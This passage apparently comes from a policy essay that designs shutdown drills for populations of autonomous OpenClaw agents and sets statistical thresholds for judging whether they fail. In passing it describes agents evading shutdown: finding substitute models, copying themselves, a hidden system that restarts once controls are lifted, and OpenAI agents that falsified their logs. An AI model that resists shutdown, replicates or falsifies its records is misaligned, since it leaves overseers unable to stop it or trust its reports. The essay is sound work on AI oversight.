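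California may go further. In September, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on requiring a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation regularly verifying that it works. The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require independent safety testing, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Regular outside checks would be an improvement on a company's own assurance, but they would test only a developer's control over its own model.

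Hua's figures from the withdrawal of Fable 5 are the closest thing to a measured test, but they measure which models developers used, not how many agents stopped.

### A drill in five stages

A drill for thousands of operators could start with nearly harmless steps and continue only if those work. The organisers would draw a random sample of agents and ask their operators to consent to the whole drill.

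| Stage | What it measures | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Message receipt | Whether an order would arrive | Criminals imitate the message |
| Announced pause of ten minutes | Whether the stop function works | An agent halts halfway through a job |
| Unannounced pause | Whether it works without preparation | Nobody is ready to take over urgent work |
| Loss of a shared dependency | How many agents find a substitute | Agents fail without reporting an error |
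| Checks over 30 days | How many restart, switch or copy themselves | Monitoring exposes private business |

In the first stage, the organisers send a message that asks for a reply and changes nothing. They should record separately whether the agent's software received it and whether a person read it. An automatic reply from Ines's server proves that a stop command could get through, but not that Ines would see a warning. The message needs a digital signature that operators can check, or criminals will soon send their own version with a link to a fake login page.

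The announced pause tests whether agents stop and restart on command. Each agent finishes any payment it has started, takes no new work for ten minutes, and then resumes. Because the pause is announced, operators are there to help if an agent ignores the command or can't restart. If stopping for a week costs Ines $400, ten minutes costs her about 40 cents, so nearly every operator might agree to the pause. Their agreement would be little evidence of how many would accept a week.

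In the unannounced pause, operators agree in advance to stop their agents once in the next six months, at a time the organisers pick at random and keep secret. Agents with urgent duties, such as scheduling nurses, should take part only if a person is ready to do the work. Too many drills could teach operators to ignore the order to stop, so the organisers would have to run them sparingly and say clearly afterwards that each was a test.

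The fourth stage takes away something the agents need. A model provider could refuse calls from 1,000 randomly chosen agents for four hours and leave another 1,000 alone for comparison. Suppose 550 agents in the first group go quiet and 50 in the second. About 50 of the 550 would have gone quiet anyway, so the refusal silenced only about 500. Of the roughly 950 agents that would otherwise have stayed active, 450 did, so about 47 percent found a substitute.

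A four-hour test covers eight of an OpenClaw agent's heartbeat turns, which is long enough to see agents switch models automatically but too short to see what operators would do by hand over the next few weeks. It also tests a cut-off by one provider while the others are still selling, so a joint cut-off would need a separate test in which providers act together. Agents may make mistakes after switching models, so the organisers should cap payments during the test and check unfinished jobs afterwards.

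Turning off the electricity supply does not prove that the agents have stopped. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) sets out six ways to control an escaped AI system, from monitoring it to cutting its electricity, and explains how each might fail. For example, an agent may have passwords that nobody knows about, or the people blocking its network connections may miss one. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. A drill that recorded only whether the grid supply was off would have counted both as successes.

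The organisers should therefore check from outside whether an agent is still active. They could email Ines's agent to ask the price of a book and see whether it answers. They could also compare her hosting company's records with her model provider's. The agent's own logs are weaker evidence, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of theirs in July.

In the final stage, the organisers would check whether any agents had come back after an hour, a day, a week and a month, and search for copies at other hosting companies. To test a month-long shutdown, they could pay some operators to keep their agents off. At $400 a week, 30 days would cost about $1,700 per operator, or a little over $500,000 for 300 operators. But the payment would give operators a reason to keep their agents off that they wouldn't have in an emergency, so the test would probably overstate how well a real shutdown would last.

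Some agents may resume when the restrictions end. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, imagines a program that watches the news and restarts a hidden AI system once the authorities relax their controls. The paper concerns far more dangerous systems than today's OpenClaw agents, but an ordinary agent set to retry its model every half hour would also resume within half an hour of a provider lifting its block. The organisers should check again after they restore service, and count any running agents that their operators had meant to leave off.

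### Testing agents whose owners have left

The owner of an unattended agent won't answer an invitation to a drill, so a drill that requires owners' consent leaves out the agents most likely to miss a warning. The organisers first need to know how common unattended agents are. Hosting companies could select 1,000 agents at random and ask each owner a simple question that the agent can't answer for them, such as one that requires a new login.

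An owner who doesn't answer hasn't necessarily gone. Suppose 300 owners don't answer within a month, and the companies telephone 100 of them. If 60 have forgotten their agent or can't be reached, then about 180 of the original 1,000 agents, or 18 percent, are probably unattended. This figure is rough, because an owner who never answers the telephone may still read the agent's messages every morning.

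The organisers should report results for this group separately, because warning owners might stop almost none of these agents, while cutting off their hosting might stop nearly all of them.

Researchers could test a cut-off by planting their own agents. They might rent 300 servers from many hosting companies, install a harmless OpenClaw agent on each, and leave them alone for six months. They would then ask the companies to list every OpenClaw agent they could find and suspend, without actually suspending any, so that real customers are not affected. The companies' staff must not know which accounts are planted. If the lists included 240 of the 300 agents, the companies' coverage of such agents would be about 80 percent. Unlike with real agents, the researchers would know exactly how many existed and which were still running.

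Planted agents are only as well hidden as researchers can make them. They also wouldn't resemble agents running on old laptops at home, which no hosting company can see. To study those agents, researchers could watch what happens during an unplanned outage at a model provider, when attended and unattended agents all lose the same service. But an outage of a few hours would again show only automatic switching.

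### Results that would refute the claim

Before the test starts, the organisers should publish what would count as failure. Otherwise they could explain away a bad result by deciding afterwards that the missing agents were never part of the population.

The organisers can test the claim that at least 95 percent of agents will stop within 24 hours and stay off for 30 days by following a random sample of 1,000 agents to the end. If 63 or more are running, the claim is very probably false, since a true claim would produce a result that bad less than 5 percent of the time. If 38 or fewer are running, the evidence supports the claim at the same 5 percent standard. A number in between is inconclusive, and they need a larger sample.

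Refuting a false claim usually takes a smaller test than confirming a true one. If only 68 percent of agents would stop, about 16 in a sample of 50 would keep running, and 6 would be enough to reject a claim that 95 percent would stop. A small pilot could therefore make a large drill unnecessary.

The first stage alone might settle the matter. If the order depends on a message that fails to reach 10 percent of agents, at most 90 percent can stop because of it, and there is no need to pause anyone's business to find out more. A reliable new list of agents could also refute the claim if it showed that more than 5 percent of all agents can't be reached through any channel.

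For agents that copy themselves, the claim fails if the remaining agents and their copies exceed 5 percent of the original population at any time in the next 30 days. If the number of remaining agents doubled every week, even a shutdown that initially stopped 99 percent of the population would fail in the third week.

The result of a successful drill also goes out of date. Carlucci and colleagues warn that routine changes in how people work can gradually weaken safeguards, and a software update can suddenly break a stop command. They also found that AI companies' public documents do not identify who has the authority to pause an AI system. A population of agents changes faster than a company's staff because thousands of new operators can arrive in a month. The organisers would therefore have to draw a new sample and repeat at least the unannounced pause.
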